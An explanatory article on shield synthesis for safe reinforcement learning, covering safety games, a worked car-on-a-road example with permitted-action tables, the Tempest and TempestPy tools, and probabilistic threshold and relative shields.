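# Shielding in reinforcement learning: synthesised runtime filters that block unsafe actions

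## What is a shield in reinforcement learning, and why is one needed?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that permits, blocks or replaces the actions of a learning agent so that a stated safety requirement holds. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the agent's environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. It then runs alongside the agent at every step, both during training and after deployment. Its guarantee depends on the model, so the shield gives no protection against hazards the model leaves out.

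In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment and picks an action. For a delivery drone, the environment includes wind, buildings and other aircraft, and an action might be a steering command. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which might be large for a delivery and slightly negative for every second in the air. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

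The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each move. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not initially know the probabilities. It tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

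To find a good policy, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it can't yet predict instead of repeating the best one found so far. This can be unsafe because an agent with no prior knowledge learns that flying into a wall is bad by doing it. Such a crash is harmless in a simulator but can damage a real drone.

### Why a penalty for accidents is not enough

Attaching a large negative reward to accidents does not guarantee safety during or after learning, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. During learning, the agent has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it.

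The other half is less obvious, since one might hope that a fully trained agent has learned its lesson. But the agent maximises an expectation, and an expectation trades one thing against another. Suppose a shortcut adds g to the return, carries a crash probability p, and a crash costs C. Taking the shortcut raises the expected return whenever g > pC. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, every shortcut with a crash probability below one in a thousand is worth taking. A drone that takes one at odds of one in two thousand, on 10,000 flights, will crash about five times on average. Nothing has malfunctioned in that case: the policy is optimal for the reward that the designer wrote down. A bigger C lowers the threshold g/C, but no finite C brings it to zero. (And all this assumes that the agent really finds the optimal policy, which a neural network trained on finite data may not.)

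In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind displaces a drone in a simulated grid world with a probability of 5%, and the reward function punishes crashes into buildings. The unshielded agent still settled on the shortest and narrowest route, seemingly accepting a relatively high risk of collision in exchange for a shorter path. Penalties can eventually work, as in a second demonstration where another drone actively tries to collide with the agent's. There, the unshielded agent learned to stay clear, but only after collisions during training.

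A very large penalty for unsafe behaviour can keep an agent from learning its task well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) tested one on a simulated robot that had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order without hitting walls or standing on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The unshielded agent with the large penalty never reached the top score, although the shielded agent and the agent with an ordinary penalty both did. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing when the simulation ended, even though its reward had risen over time. Some of those late crashes may have come from exploration, because the agent's exploration rule picks lower-valued actions some of the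 time, so the comparison may slightly understate how well penalties work. But exploration is part of training, and the aim is to keep the agent safe during training too.

### Shaping, constraining, blocking

Könighofer and colleagues divide research on safe reinforcement learning into three categories. One is shaping, which means designing the reward so that safe actions earn more reward than unsafe ones. The accident penalty is its simplest form. Shaping requires no model of the environment and works with any learning algorithm, but it has the trade-off described above.

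Constraining adds a second signal, called a cost, alongside the reward. The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. This makes the trade-off clearer, because the designer states how much harm is tolerable instead of guessing how large a penalty to put in the reward. But the limit applies to an average over many runs, so any single run can still end in disaster, and an agent that has to estimate costs from experience must first incur some.

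Blocking, or shielding, stops an unsafe action before it reaches the environment. Safety then no longer depends on the agent's estimates of reward or cost, so a badly trained agent is as safe behind the shield as a good one, though much less useful. Shielding requires a model good enough to predict which actions are unsafe. Without such a model, the first two approaches are still available, but a shield in the strict sense is not. The approaches can also be combined, with a shield blocking the worst actions and the reward discouraging those that are merely risky.

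### What goes into a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a formal safety specification during both learning and execution. They require a shield to have two properties. Correctness means that the specification holds whatever the agent tries to do, and minimum interference means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a shield could prevent every drone collision by keeping the drone on the ground.

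A shield is synthesised from a formal requirement and a safety model, which is a model of the environment reduced to what matters for safety. The same paper gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The requirement is that the tank never overflows or runs dry, and that the inflow valve, once switched on or off, keeps its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The paper expresses this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "next". The safety model states that between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn, because this has no bearing on overflow.

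These two inputs imply that the shield must forbid opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds, during which up to six litres may flow in and possibly none flow out. At 94 litres the level is still safe, so an alarm that monitored only the current level would not sound, but if the valve were opened, the agent could no longer ensure that the level stayed safe. A shield mainly does this kind of looking ahead, which algorithms carry out by solving a game between the agent and an environment that makes the worst possible moves.

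The safety model may be coarse, but in this setting it has to be conservative, meaning that anything the real environment can do must also be possible in the model. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the shield would still be correct but stricter than necessary, since opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, nine litres might come in, and the tank would overflow even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues make this condition explicit in their correctness proof, which shows that a violation can occur only after the environment has done something that the model excludes. Könighofer and colleagues add a related limit, which is that a shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system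 has recognised the obstacle.

Shields vary in how strong a guarantee they give. Some treat the environment as an adversary and rule out all violations. Others use a probabilistic model of the environment and keep the risk of each action below a threshold. Sometimes no safe action exists, so no shield can exist either. The practical option is then to relax the safety requirement, if the application allows it.

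### Before or after the choice

A shield can intervene at two points in the loop. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses, an arrangement also known as action masking. A post-shield lets the agent choose first, checks the chosen action, and replaces it if it is unsafe. (Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding.)

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends partly on the learning algorithm. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. With these, a pre-shield is simple to add and the learner still makes the final decision. A pre-shield can be awkward to fit to an algorithm with no such version. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one whose policy no longer changes and which has no information about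 the shield. During training, however, a carelessly designed post-shield can credit the reward to an action that never took place.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-shield must stay on after training. An agent trained with one may well have unsafe actions in its final policy, because the shield has always replaced them with safe ones and the agent has had no incentive to stop choosing them. The shield is still needed even if the agent is penalised for every correction.

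### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a technical meaning in this field that is both wider and narrower than the everyday one. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. More exactly, every infinite run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The tank never overflows" and "the valve stays open for at least three seconds" are safety properties. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also one, because the requirement has been violated once 30 minutes pass without an arrival.

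Without the deadline, "the drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, formally defines a liveness property as one where every finite run can be extended to an infinite run that satisfies it. However long the drone has circled, it might still arrive, so no finite observation proves a violation. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the drone eventually arrives and never hits a building" combines the liveness property "the drone eventually arrives" with the safety property "the drone never hits a building".

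The distinction between safety and liveness properties matters for shields because a shield acts at run time and sees only a finite past. For a safety property, there is always a last moment when intervening can still prevent a violation, and a good enough model identifies it. There may be no such moment for a liveness property, as any intervention may come too early when the agent might have satisfied the property by itself a little later. Shields therefore typically enforce safety properties, and enforcing liveness requires additional assumptions or mechanisms.

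### Where the idea came from

Components that only forbid actions were studied long before they were applied to learning agents. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change state through discrete events, such as the machines in a factory. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, but it cannot disable uncontrollable events such as the breakdown of a machine or the loss of a data packet. A set of behaviours is "controllable" if no uncontrollable event can carry the system out of it. The theory proves that any specification contains a unique largest controllable set, which yields the least restrictive supervisor and so guarantees minimum interference.

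Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. A supervisor can shut every door but one. The two animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first and then confines the other to its starting room. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall an anonymous referee who declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The main paper on the theory was accepted only by the third journal.

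The term "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed protecting circuit designs too complex to verify in full by attaching a small component that corrects wrong outputs, only when necessary and as little as possible. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not move from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. Earlier enforcement methods halted the offending program or delayed its outputs until they were known to be safe. A traffic light can do neither because it must always show a signal, so the shield has to correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

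Alshiekh and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the hardware paper, then extended the idea to learning agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018, mainly added the safety model. The traffic light shield needs only the rules for inputs and outputs, but the safety of a drone's next move depends on physics. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme that uses a theorem prover and covers continuous motion.

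### A car on a short road

This made-up example has all the parts of a shielding problem and is small enough to work through by hand. A car drives along a row of cells towards an obstacle. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells ahead and v is the speed (0, 1 or 2). Each step goes as follows.

- The agent picks a new speed v′ from 0, 1 and 2 that differs from v by at most 1.
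- If v′ is 0, the car stays where it is.
- If v′ is 1 or 2, the car moves v′ cells, or slips and moves v′ + 1 cells.
- If the car moves more than d cells, it crashes. Otherwise the new state is (d − m, v′), where m is the number of cells it has moved.

From the state (5, 1), for instance, the agent may choose speed 2. The car then moves two cells, or three if it slips, so the next state is (3, 2) or (2, 2). The car can slip on any move, and the rules don't specify how likely this is. The safety requirement is that the car never crashes.

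## How is a shield computed that never lets a violation happen?

For the car on the short road, shield synthesis computes an exact table of the speeds the car may choose next, given its current speed and distance from the obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues build such a table by turning the requirement into an automaton, combining the automaton with the safety model, treating the result as a game against an opponent, and solving the game. The shield prevents every violation as long as the real environment does nothing that the safety model excludes.

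### From the requirement to an automaton

Some requirements, like the car's "never crash", concern only the present state, but others depend on the past. The grid-world robot of Alshiekh and colleagues must not stand on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so whether it may stay for another step depends on how long it has already been there. This history is tracked by a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads one action and one observation at each time step and then moves to exactly one next state. Some of its states are marked as safe, and a run satisfies the requirement if the automaton never leaves them. For the bomb rule, four states are enough to count the steps.

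Because of the three-second rule, the automaton for the hot-water tank has to track how long the valve has been open or closed. It has six safe states, three for an open valve (one second, two seconds, and three or more seconds) and three for a closed valve with the same durations. Switching the valve too early leads to an error state.

The translation can take a lot of computation. Alshiekh and colleagues start from linear temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan, describes the fragment of this logic that expresses safety. Its formulas use only the operators "always" and "next", plus "and", "or" and the negation of basic statements. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a formula of length n may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. The tank's formula is far from this worst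 case. Bloem and colleagues expected shield synthesis to stay practical because even a complex system tends to have only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to write down.

### Combining the requirement with the model

The safety model is also an automaton, but it describes what can happen rather than what should. It uses a function that maps each real state to a coarse label, such as the water level rounded down to a whole litre. To be conservative, the model must accept every sequence of actions and labels that the real system can produce. The tank's model has 100 states, one per litre.

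The synthesis procedure then runs the two automata side by side on the same input. Each state of the combined system is a pair, such as "three litres, valve open for at least three seconds". Six valve states and 100 levels give 600 pairs, and two special states bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. One special state means that a requirement has been violated. The system enters the other, which they call "paradise", when the environment does something that the model rules out, such as adding five litres in a second.

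The agent wins the game in paradise, a rule that Alechina and Logan call a "debatable choice". If breaking the model counted against the agent, the environment could win every game by breaking it on the first move, and no shield would exist for any system. But because every action wins in paradise, the shield no longer blocks anything once an observation has contradicted the model. Engineers who deploy a shield would do well to treat that moment as an alarm and hand control to a backup policy.

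For a requirement like "never crash", as in the car example, the automaton has one safe state and one error state, so the combined system is no larger than the model.

### Replacing chance with an opponent

An absolute guarantee must cover every outcome with nonzero probability, however unlikely. Könighofer and colleagues therefore remove the probabilities from the Markov decision process and turn it into a game in which an opponent, the environment player, chooses among the possible outcomes. In their drone example, flying north from a certain cell takes the drone to the next cell with probability p or, if the wind interferes, into a building with probability 1 − p. In the game, the environment player decides which of the two happens. In the car example, it decides on each move whether the car slips.

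With this approach, nobody has to estimate how likely a slip is, which is hard for rare events. The same game also covers real opponents, such as another drone trying to collide. The drawback is that a once-in-a-century gust restricts the agent as much as one that occurs every minute.

The result is a safety game on a graph. The agent chooses the move in some positions and the environment player in the others. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe position, where the violation has already happened. The winning region W is the set of all positions from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

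### Solving the game backwards

The algorithm computes the complement of W, which consists of the positions the agent has lost. These are the unsafe positions and the dangerous ones, where no violation has happened yet but the environment can force one. The algorithm starts with the unsafe positions and repeatedly adds any environment position with at least one move to a lost position, and any agent position whose moves all lead to lost positions. It stops when it reaches a fixpoint, meaning there are no more positions to add.

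*The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) defines the same calculation from the agent's side. For a set of positions X, Safe(X) contains the agent positions with at least one move into X and the environment positions whose moves all lead into X. These are the positions from which the agent can guarantee reaching X in one step. The algorithm starts with X₀, the set of all positions except the unsafe ones, and computes Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ ∩ Safe(Xᵢ) until the set stops shrinking, at which point it equals W.

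A naive program re-examines every move in every round. There can be as many rounds as positions, so the running time grows with the number of positions times the number of moves. A counter for each agent position avoids the repetition:

```
Input:   agent positions, environment positions, moves,
         and the set Unsafe
         (every position has at least one move)
Output:  the winning region W

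Lost  := Unsafe
Queue := Unsafe
for each agent position v:
    count[v] := number of moves out of v

while Queue is not empty:
    take a position x out of Queue
    for each move from some v to x, with v not in Lost:
        if v is an environment position:
            add v to Lost and to Queue
        else:
            count[v] := count[v] - 1
            if count[v] = 0:
                add v to Lost and to Queue

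W := all positions not in Lost
```

Each position enters the queue at most once, and the program processes a move only when its destination leaves the queue. After the initial count, it therefore processes each move at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound, O(m) for a graph with m moves. When the algorithm stops, count[v] is the number of actions that the shield permits at v.

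### The car, deduction by deduction

As before, (d, v) is the state of a car with d free cells ahead and speed v. The agent chooses in this state. Let [d, v′] be the environment position where the agent has chosen speed v′ and only the slip is undecided. The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. The crash is lost from the start. A car that has chosen speed 1 covers one or two cells, so it may crash from [0, 1] and [1, 1]. At speed 2 it covers two or three cells, so it may crash from [0, 2], [1, 2] and [2, 2]. One possible crash is enough to lose an environment position, so these five are lost.
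2. A car already at speed 2 can't stop at once. It has to choose speed 1 or 2, and with 0 or 1 free cells both choices lead to positions lost in step 1. So (0, 2) and (1, 2) are lost. Every car at speed 0 or 1 survives because it can choose speed 0 and stay put. The state (2, 2) survives as well, since slowing to speed 1 uses up two cells at most.
3. From [3, 2], the car ends in (1, 2) or, if it slips, in (0, 2). From [4, 2], it ends in (2, 2) or, if it slips, in (1, 2). Both environment positions can therefore lead to a state lost in step 2, and both are lost.
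4. The states (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) each lose the option of choosing speed 2, but all of them can still choose speed 1. No further agent position is lost, and the algorithm stops.

The car's only dangerous states are speed 2 with 0 or 1 free cells. The shield permits a speed if the environment position it leads to is not lost:

| Free cells ahead | Permitted from speed 0 | Permitted from speed 1 | Permitted from speed 2 |
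|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The shield stops a car at speed 1 with four free cells ahead from accelerating, even though the car couldn't crash in that step because it would cover at most three cells. If it slipped, it would be at speed 2 with one free cell left. The most it could then do is slow to speed 1, and a second slip would carry it two cells forward, into the obstacle. With three free cells, accelerating leads to a dangerous state whether or not the car slips. With two or fewer, the car could crash in that same step. Five free cells are enough, because at least two remain even if the car slips.

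This table is only as reliable as the rule about slipping. Suppose ice can make the real car slip by two extra cells. At speed 1 with five free cells, the table lets the car accelerate. The car can then slide four cells and end up at speed 2 with one free cell, where the shield permits no action.

Similarly, when the tank holds between three and four litres, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues forbids closing the valve, even if it has been open long enough to switch. Once closed, the valve would have to stay closed for three seconds, and the outflow could empty the tank in that time.

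### Why checking one step is enough

At run time, the shield looks up the current state and permits an action if every outcome the model allows lies in W, without searching ahead. This one-step check can guarantee safety forever because it checks against W. If it only checked against a list of crashes, it would permit unsafe actions such as accelerating with four free cells.

Checking against W works because W is closed. An environment position in W has no move out of W, and an agent position in W has at least one move that stays inside. The algorithm would have removed any position that failed its condition. So whenever the system is in W, the agent has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the system in W whatever the environment player does. By induction, a system that starts in W stays there, and since W contains no unsafe position, no violation ever occurs. The shield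 doesn't need to look further ahead at runtime because W already stores the result of the synthesis algorithm's lookahead. Könighofer and colleagues call the winning region "inductive" because of this induction argument.

This gives the first guarantee, that every shielded policy is safe, even if the agent picks permitted actions at random or changes its policy at every step, as a learning agent does. The guarantee holds because any strategy that never leaves the winning region wins (*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, 2014). The shield can therefore be computed without information about the agent's goal.

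### Why no safe policy is ever changed

The second guarantee is permissiveness, meaning the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. A policy is safe if no environment behaviour allowed by the model can lead it to a violation.

To see why, suppose the shield blocked an action of a safe policy. The environment player would then have a reply to that action that takes the system outside W. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that in games of this kind, one of the two players has a winning strategy from every position. Outside W, that player is the environment, which can force a violation in finitely many steps whatever the agent does. The policy could therefore lead to a violation, which contradicts the assumption that it was safe. Adding the shield thus loses nothing if the agent would have found a safe policy anyway, and the safe policy with the highest return is still available.

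However, a policy is safe in this game only if it can never crash, no matter how unlikely the crash is. Suppose the car slips once in a million moves. A policy that accelerates with four free cells and then slows down crashes only if the car slips twice in a row, roughly once in a trillion attempts. The policy is still unsafe, so the shield changes it.

Like the first guarantee, this one is relative to the model. For every blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a Markov decision process that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action creates a nonzero probability of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Given only the model, the shield therefore had to block the action. But the real environment may be milder. If the real car never slips, it could accelerate with four free cells and still slow down in time, so blocking the acceleration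 is unnecessary.

Both guarantees hold for pre-shields and post-shields. Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer of a post-shield choose which permitted action replaces a blocked one. Any permitted action preserves safety, but the choice affects learning.

### Leaving out what does not matter

Computing the shield takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of features it describes. Ten features with ten values each produce ten billion combinations.

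Many features don't affect safety, so the shield's model can leave them out. Könighofer and colleagues give the examples of temperature and a drone's destination in a task where the only requirement is to avoid collisions. On a grid of 36 cells, a model that tracks the drone's position, 36 possible destinations and ten temperature bands has 12,960 states, while a model that tracks only the position has 36. The agent still sees the destination and learns to reach it. The shield's model doesn't need the reward either, so a shield may be easy to compute even when nobody can compute the best policy for the task.

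The agent and the shield can thus use very different descriptions of the same situation. In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent received the car's position and heading on a field of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield, which took two seconds to synthesise, received only which side of the car, if any, was less than 60 pixels from a wall.

Dropping a feature from the model is harmless if it doesn't affect the features that remain. If it does, the model must allow every outcome that any value of the missing feature could cause. The car model already does this: it doesn't record whether the road is wet, so it lets the environment player choose a slip at any time. This is safe but less permissive, since the car has to drive on a dry road as if it were wet.

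### When no action is safe

If the starting state lies outside W, no shield can give an absolute guarantee. For a car that starts at speed 2 with one free cell, the algorithm has proved that no strategy avoids every possible crash. The designer can then relax the requirement, refine the model if it allows behaviour that the real environment cannot produce, or accept a small, calculated risk, which again requires probabilities.

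An overly pessimistic model can also produce a shield that is correct but useless. If the environment player could make the car slip by any number of cells, every move might end in a crash, so the shield would allow only speed 0 and the car would stay parked forever. Könighofer and colleagues similarly point out that, although sensor failures can't be ruled out, a model in which the worst case always occurs is too pessimistic to yield anything useful.

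At run time, a shielded system that started in W can leave it only if the environment behaves in a way the model rules out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for this case, either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. The safety game can't identify the least risky action, because it treats all lost positions alike. For example, at speed 2 with one free cell, slowing to speed 1 leads to a crash only if the car slips, while staying at speed 2 makes a crash certain, but the game classes both actions as losing.

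### Tools: Tempest and TempestPy

Most programs that solve games on graphs don't produce shields. In *TEMPEST* (2021), Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues presented what they describe as the first tool for shield synthesis. Tempest extends Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in models such as Markov decision processes. Users describe the environment in the modelling language of PRISM-games, another such program, and add a property that states the type of shield, the requirement and a threshold. The output is a lookup table. For a pre-shield, the table lists the permitted actions in each state and the probability of staying safe after each one. For a post-shield, it gives the action that the shield passes on for each action the agent might choose. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which presents a tool for systems with continuous motion, cites Tempest as a notable tool for discrete systems.

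Tempest works with probabilities, and the absolute shield is a special case. If the user sets the permitted risk to zero and imposes no time limit, the shield allows an action only if every outcome with a positive probability lies in the winning region. This is the same condition as in the safety game.

In the largest test in the 2021 paper, a robot had to avoid other robots in a warehouse. The game graphs had between 5,184 and 186,624 states, depending on the number of shelves, and the shield had a lookahead of 14 steps. Synthesis took the same time for pre-shields and post-shields, as expected, because they differ only in how they present the solution.

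Few reinforcement learning researchers have used any of this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to the lack of a connection between the tools. Most experiments in the field run in Python, but Tempest users had to work on the command line and write their own code to read the table. To fix this, they published TempestPy in June 2026, a Python library that attaches a shield to any environment written for Gymnasium, a widely used standard interface. It takes a model in the PRISM language, a property and a threshold. A typical property is `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which stands for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the values. In a state where no action meets the threshold, its pre-shield permits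 only the least risky ones.

The user must also supply a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and the guarantee depends on this function being correct. If it reports four free cells as five, the shield looks up the wrong row and lets the car accelerate, even though the model and the game solution are correct.

The library MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat, and other actors that patrol, wander or chase the agent. A single command generates the PRISM model of such a world, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. The model matches the environment by construction, so no translation function is needed. If the world contains adversarial actors, the model is a game in which they play against the agent. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process.

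The 2026 release also addresses underestimated risk, which can invalidate a shield's guarantee. Tempest approximates probabilities step by step, and stopping too early can make the reported risk lower than the true risk. Sound methods avoid this error. Tempest already had them for Markov decision processes, and Pranger and Könighofer added them for games that mix chance with opponents. TempestPy now uses sound methods by default for both.

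Outside such grid worlds, someone still has to write the model. The model also has to be small, because Tempest stores every state individually. Its developers call this the main limitation and plan to add symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. They also plan to support a robotics simulator and a library of multi-agent environments.

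## What can a shield guarantee when some risk cannot be avoided?

When some risk is unavoidable, a shield can still keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit. Limiting this probability over a whole run is harder than limiting it for a single action, and in general requires the shield to interfere with some safe policies. The safety model is now a Markov decision process with exact probabilities, so the guarantee depends on those probabilities as well as on the list of possible outcomes.

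Because an absolute shield ignores how likely an outcome is, few actions pass its test in a very random world. Suppose a gust can push a drone one cell east at any step, whatever the drone does. Enough gusts in a row would then cause a crash from any cell with a building somewhere to its east. The winning region contains none of these cells, so the absolute shield can permit no action there, even where a crash would take ten gusts in a row, which at 5% each has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Even where an absolute shield exists, it can be extremely strict. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested one in a slippery corridor with a pit, and it allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued only reward.

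### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after it if the agent then acts as safely as possible. Let r(s, h) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps, and let R(s, a, h) be the same probability when the first action is a. The number h is the horizon. A short recursion defines both:

```
r(s, h)    = 1     if s is unsafe
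r(s, 0)    = 0     if s is not unsafe

and for every other state s and h > 0:

R(s, a, h) = sum over all s′ of  P(s, a, s′) · r(s′, h − 1)
r(s, h)    = the smallest R(s, a, h) over all actions a
```

This calculation averages over the outcomes, whereas the safety game has an opponent pick the worst one. A program computes the values for h = 0, then for h = 1, and so on. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

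Suppose the car on the short road slips with probability 0.1 on every move. At speed 1 with four free cells, a car that accelerates and then slows down crashes only if it slips twice in a row, so the risk of accelerating is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

With three free cells, the car reaches a dangerous state (speed 2, one free cell) even if it doesn't slip, and from there it crashes with probability 0.1 at best. If it does slip, it has no free cells left and a crash is certain. The risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

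The remaining values follow in the same way. Choosing speed 0 never carries any risk.

| Free cells ahead | Risk of choosing speed 1 | Risk of choosing speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

### Threshold shields

Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if its risk within h steps is at most a threshold ε, and their shield permits exactly these actions. With ε = 0.05, the car may choose speed 2 with four free cells but not with three. The absolute shield forbids speed 2 in both cases.

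A threshold shield can let the agent reach a state where no action is permitted, which an absolute shield never does as long as its model is right. If the car accelerates with four free cells and slips, it reaches a state where slowing down has risk 0.1 and keeping its speed has risk 1. Both risks exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the shield needs a fallback, such as TempestPy's rule of permitting only the least risky actions. The fallback also affects the risk of accelerating, which is 0.01 only if the car slows down after a slip.

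The shield's decisions now depend on the slip probability p. Accelerating with four free cells has risk p², so a threshold of 0.05 should permit it for any p up to about 0.22. If the engineer sets p to 0.1 but the true value on an icy road is 0.3, the true risk is 0.09 and the shield permits an action it should block. An absolute shield would still be correct, because it uses only the fact that slips are possible. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and recomputes the shield from the estimates.

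### Comparing actions with the safest one

A fixed threshold gives no guidance in a state where every action exceeds it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compared each action with the safest one available. Their relative shield, or δ-shield, has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and permits action a in state s if

δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ r(s, h).

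With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield permits only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. The safest action always satisfies the condition, so the shield always allows at least one action. The risks are stored in a lookup table and don't depend on δ, so δ can change while the agent is running. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ to permit more actions, then restore it once the agent advances again.

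Using a ratio is awkward when some action has no risk. The right-hand side is then zero, so the shield blocks every action with a positive risk unless δ is 0. At speed 1 with four free cells, the car can choose speed 0 without risk, so the relative shield never lets it accelerate, just like the absolute shield. The same rule can be far too lenient where the risk is already high. At speed 2 with one free cell, the smallest risk is 0.1. A shield with δ = 0.1 lets the car keep its speed, since 0.1 × 1 ≤ 0.1, even though doing so makes a crash certain.

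Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between risks instead of their ratio. It blocks an action if its risk exceeds the smallest available risk by more than δ. For the car, δ = 0.05 gives sensible results. The shield permits the acceleration with four free cells, forbids it with three, and forces the car to slow down in the dangerous state.

### How far ahead to count

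An event with a small constant probability at every step eventually happens with probability one. Suppose a drone has an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing at each step. Over an unlimited flight, every action has a crash risk of 1, so a threshold shield blocks them all. Over 20 steps, the unavoidable risk is only about 0.02. Könighofer and colleagues therefore usually limit the horizon, for example to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

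Jansen and colleagues give another reason to keep the horizon short, which is that errors in a learned model add up as the horizon grows. They learned part of their model from observations and used a horizon of ten steps.

If the horizon is too short, the shield underestimates risk. In the car example, a one-step horizon gives accelerating with three free cells a risk of 0, because the car covers at most three cells in that step. The crash comes one step later. A two-step horizon is enough to find all the risks in the table above. Other hazards take longer to develop. In the video game *Pac-Man* with three or four ghosts, the ten-step shield of Jansen and colleagues could not keep the player from being surrounded before finishing the game.

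### Small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps should be at most 0.1.

At every step, B has a risk of exactly 0.1, because the agent could choose A at every later step. A threshold shield with ε = 0.1 therefore permits B every time. An agent that takes B at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Risk accumulates in the same way for a car. If it accelerates with four free cells on each of 100 trips, at a risk of 0.01 per trip, the probability of at least one crash is about 0.63.

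The problem is that the definition of risk assumes the agent acts as safely as possible after the action in question, and nothing makes it do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that even with their shield, a series of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. They mention a stricter definition, which assumes the worst possible choices after the action. A threshold on this stricter risk bounds the risk of the whole run, but it can block every action. This always happens for the car if the horizon is unlimited, because the worst later choice is to drive straight into the obstacle, which gives every action a risk of 1, including standing still.

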